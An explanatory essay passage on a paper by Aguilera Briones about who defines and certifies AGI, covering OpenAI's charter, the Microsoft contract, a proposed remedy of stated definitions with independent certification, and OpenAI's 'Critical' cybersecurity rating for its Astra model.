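A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules. OpenAI wrote the charter and gains from either verdict, since announcing AGI helps it attract investment and denying AGI helps it avoid regulation. Nobody has the job of certifying that a system meets the charter's definition. The audit is right not to treat a stake in the verdict as proof of bad faith, because almost everyone who knows enough to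 define AGI has one.

Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the rules and assigned the ratings. He states that other evaluators have not yet tested whether they would reach the same ratings, and discloses that wider use of the framework would help his research programme. His evidence on AI systems comes from 2024 and 2025, when the best entry in the ARC-AGI competition scored 24 per cent. Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 removed much of the support for his finding that a definition based on efficient learning would reject current systems.

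The Microsoft contract fits the audit well, because the companies changed in 2025 who would verify AGI and then made the verdict less important commercially in 2026. They could renegotiate because both had signed the contract. A government that writes "AGI" into a law and relies on a company's definition has no such power to renegotiate it. The paper raises particular concern about countries that mostly import AI. The 19 countries in a Latin American index produce about 6.6 per cent of world output but receive about 1.12 per cent of global investment in AI, so they have little influence over the definitions that companies and standards bodies adopt.

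Under the proposed remedy, anyone who claims that AGI has arrived should first specify the definition, the comparison group, the tasks and the person or body that will certify the result. Public institutions should also be able to challenge a definition written elsewhere, refuse later changes to it and certify results themselves. They would need enough expertise to examine other people's definitions, but wouldn't have to write their own.

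With the first part in place, Brockman and his critics would have been arguing about the same thing when they disagreed about Astra. Suppose OpenAI had announced in August that one system must outperform the median worker, without supervision, at work that earns more than half of American wages, and had appointed outside testers. Jobs that people can do from home account for at most 46 per cent of those wages, so Astra would have failed unless it could also do enough of the desk or physical work in other jobs. If OpenAI had counted only desk work, the testers could have measured whether Astra passed.

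The remedy would not have made them agree on a definition. Agüera y Arcas would still think that AGI arrived years ago, and Bach would still want a system that learns from less. Aguilera Briones accepts this, and thinks that accountable institutions should choose the definition and that better tests will not reveal which one is right. An independent panel could have told the public whether Astra passed a stated test, but not whether passing it amounts to AGI.

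OpenAI did apply one threshold to Astra at launch. Android Authority reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI initially limited access to selected organisations. The level concerns a specific danger, so OpenAI could apply it without first agreeing with anyone about general intelligence. But OpenAI's own leaders make the final decisions under its safety framework, which is a weakness here too.
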